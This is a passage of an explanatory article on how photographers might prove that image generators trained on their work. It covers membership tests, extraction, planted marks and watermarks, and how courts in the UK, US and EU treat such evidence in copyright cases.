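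The paraphrases must come from a different model family than the target. A membership test can mistake generated images for training images when it is run on the model that made them or on another model of the same family. Łapacz and colleagues therefore use Stable Diffusion when the target is autoregressive (it builds an image piece by piece) and an autoregressive generator when the target is a diffusion model. When they used the same family for both, the estimated shares fell well below the true ones.

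Generated pictures also contain fine traces of the generator's autoencoder. A photograph has no such traces, so a classifier could use them to separate the two sets whether or not the generator was trained on the suspect pictures. To prevent this, NU-DUI passes the suspect pictures through the same autoencoder, which adds similar traces and leaves the content almost unchanged.

NU-DUI then measures each picture with several membership tests and combines the results into a score. One version estimates the share used by comparing how the scores are distributed in the two sets. Suppose 80% of the paraphrases have low scores, but only 40% of the pictures in the suspect set do. If all the low scores in the suspect set come from non-members, then non-members make up 40/80, or half, of the set. The developer is therefore estimated to have used the other half.

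This calculation works only if some range of scores contains almost no members. Otherwise it counts some members as non-members and underestimates the share used. With the invented gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the range containing the lowest 1% of non-member scores would also contain more than 0.5% of member scores. The estimate would then be only about 40% even if the developer had used every picture. The method may therefore work poorly on web-scale models, where the evidence from each picture is weak.

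On RAR-XXL, an autoregressive generator, the best version of NU-DUI had a mean error of 0.058, or about 6 percentage points, with 1,000 suspect pictures. The whole process took 42.5 minutes on one A100 processor, far less time than it takes to train even one reference model. On the other three autoregressive models, the best version's error was about 10 or 11 points.

The results were much worse on the only diffusion model, with mean errors between 22 and 28 points. The true shares ranged from 10% to 100%, so always answering "55%" would have given a mean error of 25 points. The autoencoder step was meant to reduce the error, but it increased the best version's error on this model from 13 points to 22. With real unused pictures for comparison, the error was only 7 to 10 points, so the main problem seems to be the synthetic comparison set.

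All five models were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs have simple labels such as a dog's breed. NU-DUI uses those labels to guide the paraphrasing. An artist's portfolio may be harder to paraphrase, because the generator could keep the subject of an ink drawing but lose the artist's style. The suspect set and the paraphrases would then differ in style as well as in membership.

Łapacz and colleagues also didn't test the case in which the developer used none of the pictures, which is what a defendant would normally claim. An error of 6 points at other shares doesn't show what NU-DUI would estimate when the true share is zero. Tong and colleagues included that case when they tested DUCI on a language model fine-tuned on books, and the estimates were off by an average of 17 points. Łapacz and colleagues say that ordinary dataset inference already covers cases where no pictures were used,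 but that method requires the unused comparison set that NU-DUI was designed to replace. An artist without such a set couldn't rely on a NU-DUI estimate of 10% to show that the developer had used any of her work.

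## Can copied outputs, planted marks or watermarks prove more?

Outsiders can't reliably establish the false-positive rate of a membership test or dataset inference on a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence that don't require retraining the model: a near-exact copy of a picture in the model's output, a random mark planted before publication, and a watermark that carries over into what the model generates.

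### When the model reproduces the picture

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce one of its training images. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion. They counted a generated image as a copy if its root-mean-square pixel difference from a training image was at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible difference). For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

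They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. A generator normally gives a different picture each time, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 results were nearly identical. This recovered 94 training images under the 0.15 rule, and they found 13 more by eye. They give the total as 109, although these figures add up to 107. Most of the recovered images were photographs of people, and about 35% carried an explicit restrictive copyright notice.

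Newer results come from autoregressive generators, which can continue a picture from its first part. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave three such models parts of ImageNet training photographs and recovered up to 698 of the photographs with only 5,000 generations. The table shows both sets of results. "Outliers" are the pictures least like the rest of the training data.

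| Model | What the researchers tried | Training pictures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated pictures | 94 by the rule, 13 more by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 outliers | 0 |
| Imagen (Google) | 1,000 most duplicated pictures | 23 |
| Imagen (Google) | 500 outliers | 3 |
| 16 small CIFAR-10 models | About a million images, no prompts | 1,280 |
| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | Completing partial pictures | 698 |
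| RAR-XXL (autoregressive) | Completing partial pictures | 36 |
| MAR-H (autoregressive) | Completing partial pictures | 5 |

A near-exact copy is persuasive without reference models because there are so many other pictures the model could have produced. Zhang and colleagues express this as a rough bound on the false-positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal P|}{|\mathcal U|}$$

*P* is the set of prompts tried, and *U* is the set of pictures that would be plausible responses. Suppose the photographer makes 500,000 attempts to reproduce her street market photo, and a trillion market pictures would fit her prompts equally well. A model that never trained on her photo would match it by chance in about one of every two million such searches.

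Nobody can measure *U*, and the bound assumes that all the pictures in it are about equally likely, which is reasonable for pictures of a crowded market but not of an empty sky. When Nasr and colleagues first searched the CIFAR-10 output for close matches, nearly all of them were blue skies or green landscapes that the models had not memorised. They changed the rule to count a match only if the generated image was much closer to one training picture than to that picture's nearest neighbours. The photographer should therefore rely on a match in the accidental details, such as the position of every passer-by. Any part of her picture that she uploads with the prompt can't count as evidence.

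Failing to extract a picture is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Extraction recovered only about 0.03% of the 350,000 duplicated pictures, all of which were in Stable Diffusion's training set. At that rate, a failed attempt lowers a 50% probability of use to 49.99%. On the small CIFAR-10 models, extraction recovered 2.5% of the collection, while LiRA detected 71% of members on similar models at a false-positive rate of 1%.

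The pictures that can be extracted are also unusual, since Stable Diffusion reproduced images most often when its training data held at least 100 copies of them. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates before training reduces this kind of memorisation. A developer could therefore train on one copy of every picture in a portfolio and leave little to extract. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier work found that a model's dependence on text prompts contributes to copying about as much as duplication does, so the photographer's attempts may fail simply because she doesn't know the caption used in training.

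### A random mark and the ranking bound

A photographer who plans ahead can run a test with a provable false-positive rate. Before publishing a picture, she writes down *N* possible marks, such as faint noise patterns, draws one at random, and publishes the picture with that mark. Later she measures the model's loss on the picture with each of the *N* marks and ranks the marks from lowest loss to highest. If the developer did not train on the picture, the chance that the published mark ranks in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*.

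To prove this, take any model that the developer might have trained without the picture. It puts the *N* marks in some order, and only *k* of them can fill the top *k* places. Since the model does not depend on the draw, the published mark is equally likely to be any of the *N*, so its chance of being one of those *k* is at most *k*/*N*. This is true of every such model *f*, so it is also true on average over all the models that training could have produced:

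$$\Pr[\text{rank}\le k]=\mathbb E_f\!\left[\frac{\text{number of marks that } f \text{ puts in the top } k}{N}\right]\le\frac{k}{N}$$

With 1,000 marks, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1% if she requires the published mark to rank first, and at most 1% if she accepts any place in the top ten. If several marks tie, she has to give the published one the worst of the tied places.

LiRA uses many OUT models to show how unusual the target's loss is. Here she compares the published version's loss with the losses of the 999 unpublished versions, all scored by the one model she has. This comparison is valid because she drew the published mark at random. The "bad" model that defeated ordinary comparison sets, one with a strangely low loss on a single picture, can mislead her only if she happened to draw the mark that produces that low loss. The photograph is otherwise the same in every version,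 so its difficulty affects all of them.

The proof holds only if the draw is random and she can show that it was. If she looks through the 1,000 versions and publishes the one she likes best, the bound no longer applies. She could deposit the list of marks and the result of the draw with a third party before posting the picture, and she must keep the other 999 versions private.

The draw must also have no effect on the model unless the developer trained on the marked picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend marks that carry no useful information, which other people are unlikely to quote or imitate. A repost would also carry the mark, so a positive result can't show which website the developer took the picture from. Finally, she has to choose the scoring method in advance. If she tries ten noise levels and reports the best rank, the bound for first place rises from 0.1% to 1%.

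The bound applies only to false positives. If the mark is too faint for the model to learn, the published version will rank no better than the others, and the test will fail to detect the training.

### Pooling many marked pictures

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, used the same idea with only two versions of each picture. Their software computes a faint pattern, adds it to the picture to make one version and subtracts it to make the other. No pixel changes by more than 10 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The owner tosses a coin to decide which version of each picture to publish, and keeps the other.

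She then runs a membership test on both versions and counts how often the published one looks more like a member. If the developer used none of her pictures, each comparison is like a fair coin toss. With 1,000 pictures, she should count about 500, and a count of 550 or more would happen by chance less than one time in 1,000.

Choosing by coin toss which version to publish solves the main problem with testing a portfolio, which was finding a fair comparison set. The published and unpublished versions don't differ systematically, so adding more pictures can't magnify such a difference. Pictures from the same shoot aren't a problem either, because the creator tosses separately for each one.

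More pictures still make the test more sensitive. If training raised the published version's chance of scoring higher from 50% to 55%, she would have about an even chance of reaching the threshold of 550 with 1,000 pictures. With 5,000 pictures, she would almost certainly pass an equally strict threshold.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, with an owner who supplied 10% of the training pictures. It detected the training in all 20 trials in every setting, and gave no false positives in 20 trials on models trained without the marked pictures. Twenty trials are too few to confirm their 5% limit on false positives, but they proved that limit mathematically. The method also worked on a language model and on networks that turn images into numerical descriptions.

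They did not test image generators. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in a collection of a billion would supply 0.0001% of the training data, far less than 10%. She would also need a score that responds to faint marks. The obvious candidate is the denoising loss, which isn't available through a website.

Others have extended the approach. *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2025) adapts it to single images, again for classifiers and similar networks. *RepoMark* (2025) marks computer code by renaming variables and adds up the published version's rank over many files. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* plants invisible characters in text and ranks them against marks held back from publication. It detected 96.7% of cases, with no false positives, when 4% of the fine-tuning documents were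 marked.

The owner can also check her evidence as it accumulates and stop when it is strong enough. This would normally raise the false-positive rate, but the Duke University dissertation *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* describes a test that keeps the rate within its set limit whenever she stops. The dissertation also presents AcidWash, which a developer can use to clean marked data before training and so weaken the test.

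Planting a mark does not by itself guarantee a reliable error rate. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) found that one earlier marking method greatly underestimated its false positives. Strengthening that method's marks improved detection but distorted the pictures more.

### Watermarks that reappear in the output

A tester can check for a training-set watermark using only prompts, because she looks for a shared signal in the pictures the model generates instead of measuring how the model responds to her own files, as she would with a random mark. *SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple watermark for text-to-image models, in which the owner blends a little of one secret image into every picture in her collection.

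The software first splits each picture into frequencies, which range from broad areas of light and colour to fine texture. It then moves the picture's frequencies slightly towards those of the secret image:

$$\hat X=X+\alpha M\,(V-X)$$

Here *X* holds the frequencies of the picture and *V* those of the secret image. The mask *M* is 1 for the broadest shapes and falls towards 0 for fine detail, and the strength *α* is 0.02. The change is hard to see, and marking each picture takes about 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor. The owner also trains a small classifier to tell her original pictures from the marked copies, and later runs it on images from the suspect model.

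When Ho and colleagues hid equally strong marks in different frequency ranges, the marks in the low frequencies, which represent broad shapes, carried over into the generated images most reliably.

They compared SpectralCanary with three earlier methods by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 on Pokémon pictures. In some experiments they altered the marked pictures before or during training, by cropping, mirroring and recolouring them, by writing new captions, or by having another generator redraw them. The table shows how often each method correctly decided, from 30 generated images, whether a model had trained on marked pictures. Half of the models had not, so guessing would score 50%. The first figure in each cell is for version 1.5 and the second for 3.5:

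| Method | What it adds | No alteration | Cropping, mirroring, recolouring | New captions | Redrawn pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralCanary | Broad shapes from a secret image | 100%, 100% | 99.6%, 58.5% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| EnTruth | A few template pictures with a trigger phrase | 100%, 82% | 100%, 90.3% | 78.7%, 50% | 100%, 90% |
| SIREN | A faint learned signal | 100%, 100% | 52.3%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 99.7%, 50% |
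| DIAGNOSIS | Slight warping and a trigger word | 100%, 63.7% | 100%, 88.6% | 50%, 73.1% | 100%, 65% |

New captions hurt the two methods that depend on a trigger in the caption. SpectralCanary's one failure is more worrying, because developers routinely crop and mirror their training pictures. The mark was still detectable in that case. With a threshold set on models trained with the alterations, the classifier recognised 65.9% of individual generated images at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the 58.5% comes from a threshold set on models trained without them, and a real accuser would rarely know which alterations the developer had made.

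The false-positive rate is also less certain than for a random mark. Ho and colleagues measured it on clean models fine-tuned on the unmarked originals, with only five such models for each cell of the table. Their statistical test on 30 images can give extremely small p-values, but these don't account for differences between clean models. For example, fine-tuning a model on somebody else's pictures with similar lighting could shift all 30 scores together. Ho and colleagues say that real use would require more clean models for comparison, and that a positive result is not "standalone proof of unauthorized use".

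The owner could get a provable rate by combining the two ideas. She would draw the secret image at random from 1,000 candidates, build a classifier for each in the same way, and rank the candidates using the suspect model's output. The *k*/*N* bound would then apply.

All of these experiments involved fine-tuning on at most 1,000 pictures, usually for 80 passes. With SpectralCanary, the classifier recognised 73% of generated images after only five passes, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But pretraining usually makes about one pass over a vastly larger collection, and Ho and colleagues did not test mixing marked pictures into a larger unmarked set.

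The owner must also keep the secret image private, because anyone who has it and knows the settings can reverse the formula and remove nearly all of the mark. If she reveals it to prove her case, she would need a new one for later work. Ho and colleagues tried attacks that didn't use the secret image, and these removed the signal only by badly damaging the pictures or the resulting model.

### Pictures that are already online

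The photographer can't plant a mark or watermark in a picture that a crawler has already collected. If she replaces the files on her website with marked ones, a later crawl may collect them, but unmarked copies will remain on other sites and in existing training sets. Marks are therefore useful for new work and future models, especially if she worries that someone will fine-tune a generator on her portfolio.

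She can try extraction on her old pictures, even through Midjourney's website. She doesn't need the training set, because she can compare each output with her own file. Her chances are best with a picture that hundreds of other sites have copied.

The likelihood-ratio test also works on pictures already online, and it can detect many that a model would never reproduce. But a creator needs the model's loss and suitable reference models to run it, which in practice limits her mostly to fine-tuned models she can download. If a commercial generator processed an ordinary portfolio picture only once in pretraining, she probably cannot prove it with any of these methods.

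## What would a positive result prove in a copyright claim?

If the judge admits a positive result as evidence and both sides accept its error rate, the photographer has shown that the developer probably trained its model on her picture. That is only one part of a copyright claim. The other parts depend on any contracts covering the picture, where the training took place and what its purpose was. The test can't establish these because they don't affect the model's loss.

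The rules differ between countries, but a claim over training broadly turns on six points:

| Point at issue | What a positive result adds | What else would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer owns the copyright or has another right to sue | Nothing | Original files, employment contracts, licences |
| Somebody copied her picture to train the model | Evidence of copying, if the training image really was hers | The training set or records of it |
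| The company she is suing did the copying | A link to a model, not to a company | Records of who ran the training |
| The company had no permission | Nothing | Agency agreements, licences |
| The copying happened where the court's law applies | Nothing | The location of the servers |
| No defence applies | Very little | The purpose of the copying, harm to her market, opt-outs |

An American photographer suing at home also generally has to register the picture with the US Copyright Office first.

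Membership is good evidence of copying because a developer has to copy a picture to train on it. In the London case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the picture agency Getty Images sued the company behind Stable Diffusion. According to the judge, Smith (2025), Stability described downloading each image from its web address, storing it on rented servers, and loading temporary copies into the memory of the processors that did the training.

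A negative result would not rule out infringement. A developer may download a picture and then filter it out before training. The download could still infringe copyright, but no membership test could detect the download, because the picture was never in the training set.

### What Getty could and could not prove

Getty sued Stability in January 2023, alleging that it had scraped millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Getty's copyright claims failed even though Stability admitted much of what a membership test would try to show. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some images from Getty's websites, and that the English-language part of LAION listed about 12.3 million of Getty's photographs and other items. It also agreed not to dispute that several versions of the model had been trained on 17 particular works, so Getty needed no membership test for those.

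The biggest obstacle was territory, because British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom and Stability said that the training took place on Amazon servers abroad. Getty acknowledged that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its training claim shortly before closing arguments. In a later ruling, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, dismissed the claim but had the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it. Getty may still be able to sue in the country where the training happened. A membership test could not have shown where that was, because a model's loss on a picture does not depend on the location of the servers.

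Getty also had trouble proving ownership. Two of the 17 works were photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba, an Australian cricket ground. Getty said that one of its Australian companies had employed the photographer in 2015 and had passed the copyright on, but the only employment contract it could produce was with a different Getty company. Its personnel records listed him as working for the first company from 1998, eight years before that company existed. Smith found that Getty had not proved that it owned either picture, although Stability did not dispute that its models had trained on both.

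For other pictures, Getty relied on licences from photographers and could sue only if those licences were exclusive. Seven of the sample agreements were not exclusive. A freelance photographer will usually have a simpler case, but she should check what she has signed, because clients may hold the copyright in some of her work, as they do in some of Hollie Mengert's.

Getty also wanted a finding on how many of its works had been used in training. Smith declined, partly because she would have had to settle the rights in each work separately, which she called "plainly impractical". Another reason was that filters might have removed some of the listed pictures before training. A method such as DUCI, which estimates how much of a collection a developer used, could in principle help with the filtering problem but not with the rights.

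A membership test on an early version of Stable Diffusion also would not show whom to sue. Academic researchers in Germany developed the first versions using computing power from Stability. Smith held that Stability was not directly liable for the release of those versions through the research group's web pages.

### Are the model's weights a copy?

With the training claim gone, Getty argued that the model itself was unlawful. British law restricts importing and distributing an "infringing copy", which can include something made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making its weights had involved copying Getty's pictures. It did not claim that the model stores those pictures.

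Smith accepted that a file with no physical form can be an infringing copy, but ruled that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had qualified for the fraction of a second in which it contained copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's pictures. The weights of the first versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, while the full LAION-5B collection is about 64,000 times as large.

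On this reasoning, a positive LiRA result would not help Getty, because it would show that training on a picture had changed the weights, and Smith accepted that it had.

Evidence that training images can be extracted from the model might matter more than a positive membership test. The expert witnesses in Getty's case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. Nasr and colleagues note that lawyers and computer scientists still debate whether a model that can reproduce a picture "contains" it.

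One week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs. The evidence was that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. A high LiRA score would be a weak substitute for that evidence, because a model can have an unusually low loss on a picture without being able to reproduce it.

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a key question for the appeal is whether a model has to store an actual copy. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

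If Getty wins, proof of membership will become much more useful in Britain, because a claimant could rely on training that happened abroad as long as people in Britain had downloaded the model. That would cover Stable Diffusion but probably not a generator available only through a website, since Smith found that using a hosted service does not import the model. Downloadable models are also the ones whose loss an outsider can measure.

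### Whose picture was it?

A positive result is ambiguous even as evidence of copying, because a membership test responds to what a picture looks like, not to where the developer got the file. This is probably why duplicated pictures were the hardest for LiRA on CIFAR-10. When a picture appears twice, about half of the OUT models for one copy (those trained without it) will have trained on the other. The losses of the IN and OUT models then overlap, so the score is weak evidence about either copy.

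Another site may have reposted the photographer's street market picture without asking her. A developer that trained on the repost still copied her work, because copyright protects the picture rather than a particular file. She would have much the same claim as if the crawler had taken the picture from her own site. But the source could affect a defence, for example if she had barred crawlers from her site and the other site had not.

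A photographer may have placed the picture with an agency that licensed it to the developer. Getty, for instance, offers an image generator trained on licensed pictures from its library. A photographer with work in that library could get a correct positive result on that generator and have no claim, if her contract allows this use. If it doesn't, she may have a dispute with the agency as well as the developer.

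The version of the file that a test flags can sometimes indicate how the developer got the picture. Getty puts a watermark on the pictures on its websites and supplies clean versions only to customers with a licence. If a test flagged the watermarked version of a picture but not the clean one, that would suggest that the developer scraped it. However, the two versions are so alike that a test might well flag both. A positive result for the clean version alone would not prove that the developer had a licence, because a newspaper may have licensed the picture and posted it where a crawler could collect it.

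The training image could also be somebody else's photograph of the same market. Copyright covers the photographer's treatment of the scene, not the scene itself, so a person who independently took a similar picture has not copied hers. If that picture caused the positive result, the result is a false positive for her purposes, and any claim over the picture belongs to the other photographer. If the training image was a close painting of her photograph, it may reproduce enough of the original that copying the painting indirectly copies her work.

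Software that looks for duplicates cannot settle whether one picture was copied from another. To find near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training data, Nasr and colleagues used a neural network to reduce each picture to 512 numbers, then looked for pictures with similar numbers. Two people who photographed the same stall from the same spot could easily produce such a pair without either copying the other.

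A licensed copy or a lookalike can decide a civil case. Suppose that after a positive result there is a 90% chance that the model trained on the photographer's picture or something very like it. If there is a 30% chance that any such image was a licensed copy or another person's work, the probability of unlicensed copying is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. That is more likely than not. If the 30% becomes 50%, the probability falls to 45%, and even a perfect membership test could raise it only to 50%. In that situation she would gain more from finding out where her picture had appeared online than from a better test. (In some legal systems the developer has to prove that it had a licence, which would help her.)

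### Fair use and data mining

American developers usually rely on fair use, and a positive membership result does little to defeat that defence because a developer can admit the copying and argue that it was fair. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) explains that courts assess fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the market for the original.

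By July 2025 two lower courts had accepted fair use for AI training, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). Both cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, concerned books and language models. In *Kadrey*, the authors lost largely because they offered too little evidence of market harm, so other claimants might still win with better evidence.

The judge in *Bartz* ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. A membership test could not have shown which books were pirated, because a model has the same loss on a book whether the developer bought it or pirated it.

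Neither ruling binds other American courts. In September 2026, Mills reported that a case brought by authors against OpenAI was still moving towards summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. Proof that a developer used a picture will do little for a copyright claim in the United States if courts generally accept fair use for training, but much more if they decide that image generators harm the market for the pictures used to train them.

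European Union copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. A photographer who never opted out may therefore have no claim, even if she can prove that her picture was in the training set. If she opted out in 2024, she would have to show that the developer copied the picture after that, and a membership test cannot show when the copying happened.

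The German photographer Robert Kneschke lost a case of this kind against LAION, although nobody disputed that LAION had downloaded a copy of one of his pictures while compiling its collection. A Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024 under a related exception for scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the decision in December 2025.

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on AI training. In November 2026 one of its Advocates General, who advise the judges, gave an opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, where a Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles. Szpunar (2026) accepted that training involves copying protected works, but considered that the data-mining exception can cover this. In his view, it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harms their owners. If the judges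 agree, many European claims will depend on whether the owner opted out.

However, Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, gives two reasons. The publisher relied on a special right that covers only the online use of press articles, and training is not an online use. There was also no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

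Only the second reason could affect a photographer who relies on ordinary copyright. A positive membership result might be most useful to her at this early stage, by giving a court reason to consider the training claim at all. The opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation.

Evidence of extraction could also be more effective than a membership result against the data-mining defence. The Munich court held that this exception did not cover the lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

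### Membership as proof of access

*GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning*, by Chien, Saha and colleagues, proposes a formal role for membership tests in American copyright cases. The paper, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, treats infringement as a matter of access, meaning that the model trained on the work, and similarity, meaning that its outputs are substantially similar to the work.

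Chien and colleagues then turn each element into a game between the plaintiff and the defendant. Access becomes a membership game, in which the plaintiff tries to tell whether the model trained on the work. Similarity becomes a reconstruction game, in which she tries to recover the work itself. Her evidence is measured by how well she does in each game. They also prove that "near access-freeness", an existing mathematical standard meant to show that a generator avoids copying, gives no meaningful guarantee in either game.

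The scheme suits disputes about a generator's output. If a service produced a picture very like the photographer's market scene, the developer might call the resemblance a coincidence, and a positive membership result would be a good rebuttal. But to prove access, American courts normally require only a reasonable opportunity to copy. A listing in LAION's index might be enough, so the membership game could require stronger proof than the law does. The reconstruction game is only a rough guide to legal similarity, because an output can infringe by taking a distinctive composition without being a near-exact copy.

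Requiring a photographer to prove both membership and extraction is a poor fit for claims about training itself. In such a claim, the infringing copy is the file the developer downloaded, which shows her picture whatever the generator later produces. Membership is then evidence of the copying as well as of access, and she does not need to extract anything from the generator. A court that required both proofs would reject almost every training claim, because extraction rarely succeeds even on heavily duplicated pictures.

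## Would a court admit the result and rely on it?

A judge first decides whether the photographer may use a membership test as evidence, which is the question of admission. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much the test proves, which is its weight. An admitted flag that multiplies the odds by three may not change anyone's mind, and even one that multiplies them by 440 can't count if the judge excludes it.

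None of the rulings on AI training described so far depended on a membership test. Stability accepted that it had used some of Getty's images, and the Munich court relied on lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. Ertan, Böge and colleagues point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) that the fair-use ruling in *Bartz* was based entirely on documents and the company's admissions. We therefore have to use the general rules on expert evidence to work out how a judge would treat LiRA.

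### Rule 702

American copyright claims go to the federal courts, where Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since an amendment in December 2023, the party calling the expert has had to show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge decide the facts
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
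- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters of weight for the jury. If the developer objects that the photographer's reference models are nothing like its own, the judge has to decide whether the method is reliable enough before the jury hears the result, rather than simply leaving the objection to the jury.

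The amendment also tightened the last requirement, partly to stop forensic experts from overstating their conclusions. Suppose the photographer's expert measures a false-positive rate of 1% and tells the court she is 99% certain the developer used the picture. The judge could exclude that opinion even if the test was sound.

### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five considerations for judging whether a scientific method is reliable. Judges apply them flexibly, so a method can fail one and still be admitted.

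One consideration is whether the method can be tested and has been. LiRA does well on this for models with known training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports the numbers of correct flags and false alarms for 16 diffusion models trained for the study, and describes the experiment well enough for others to repeat it. Outsiders cannot make the same count for a commercial generator. The developer could cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. There is a large gap between a model that made thousands of passes over 25,000 tiny pictures and one that processed a billion pictures about once.

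Publication and peer review also favour LiRA. Carlini and colleagues presented it at a leading security conference in 2022, and many other groups have since tried to reproduce or improve it. The developer could use some of those groups' findings in cross-examination, such as the poor results several got from the offline version. Newer tests have had less scrutiny. Joseph and Hoshen's base-checkpoint test, which gave the best results on fine-tuned models, dates only from October 2026.

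The known or potential error rate is the hardest of the five factors to satisfy for a commercial model, because outsiders have no sure way to measure it. *Daubert* sets no maximum, so a false-positive rate of 5% would not automatically exclude a test. A jury can allow for a high error rate if it knows the rate, but it would struggle to weigh a result when the rate might be 1% or 17%.

Judges also consider whether there are standards for carrying out the test, and researchers have not agreed on a protocol for LiRA. The tester chooses the noise level, the number of reference models and the threshold, and these choices can change the result. For Jebreel and Sánchez's regularised classifiers, the false-positive rate changed more than tenfold depending on whether the test used a separate standard deviation for each picture or a single one for all of them. An expert can partly make up for the lack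 of a common protocol by writing her own before she starts.

The last consideration is general acceptance among specialists. Computer scientists widely accept LiRA as a way to measure how much a model leaks about its training data when the auditor has that data, but they disagree about whether membership tests can prove what a company trained on. Dubiński and colleagues designed CDI for legal proceedings, while Zhang and colleagues argue that a test on ordinary pictures cannot prove this for a large commercial model. Ertan and colleagues found that membership tests on text models become much weaker when a developer paraphrases its training data.

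### The best argument for each side

The photographer's best precedent is probably a DNA case, *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). A federal appeals court reversed a decision to exclude results from STRmix, a program that calculates likelihood ratios for mixtures of several people's DNA. The program had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times as likely if the defendant had contributed to it as if he had not. American courts are therefore already used to likelihood ratios calculated by software, and LiRA compares two hypotheses in the same way.

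She could add that the developer is responsible for much of the uncertainty, because it knows which pictures it used and could produce its records to show that her test is wrong. This is a good reason for a judge to order disclosure, but it doesn't make the test more reliable, and Rule 702 has no exception for cases where the opposing party withholds information.

The developer would reply that the comparison with DNA fails because the expert has no models known to have been trained like Midjourney's but without the photographer's picture. DNA laboratories can check STRmix on mixtures whose contributors they know, prepared much like the samples in real cases, and they have databases showing how common each genetic variant is. A jury might also give a precise-looking score of 43 more weight than it deserves. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the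 jury substantially outweighs its value.

The photographer has the better argument when the generator is a fine-tuned model whose base is public, because the expert can repeat the fine-tuning hundreds of times without the disputed picture and count the false alarms. For a commercial generator trained on web images, the developer has the better argument. In cases between these two, a judge could admit the measured losses but forbid the expert to state an error rate or a likelihood ratio that the data don't support. American judges have limited firearms examiners' testimony in a similar way, allowing them to describe a match but not to claim certainty.

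### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. According to the legal news service Law360, the first draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments.

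Public comments were mixed, and most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman reports that the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances. It then held back the new version so that technology specialists could examine it in the autumn.

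Proposed Rule 707 is not in force as of December 2026 and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version would take effect for more than three years. The committee met again in Boston on October 15 and, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), opened with a panel on deepfakes, which raise a different problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort to write evidence rules for AI.

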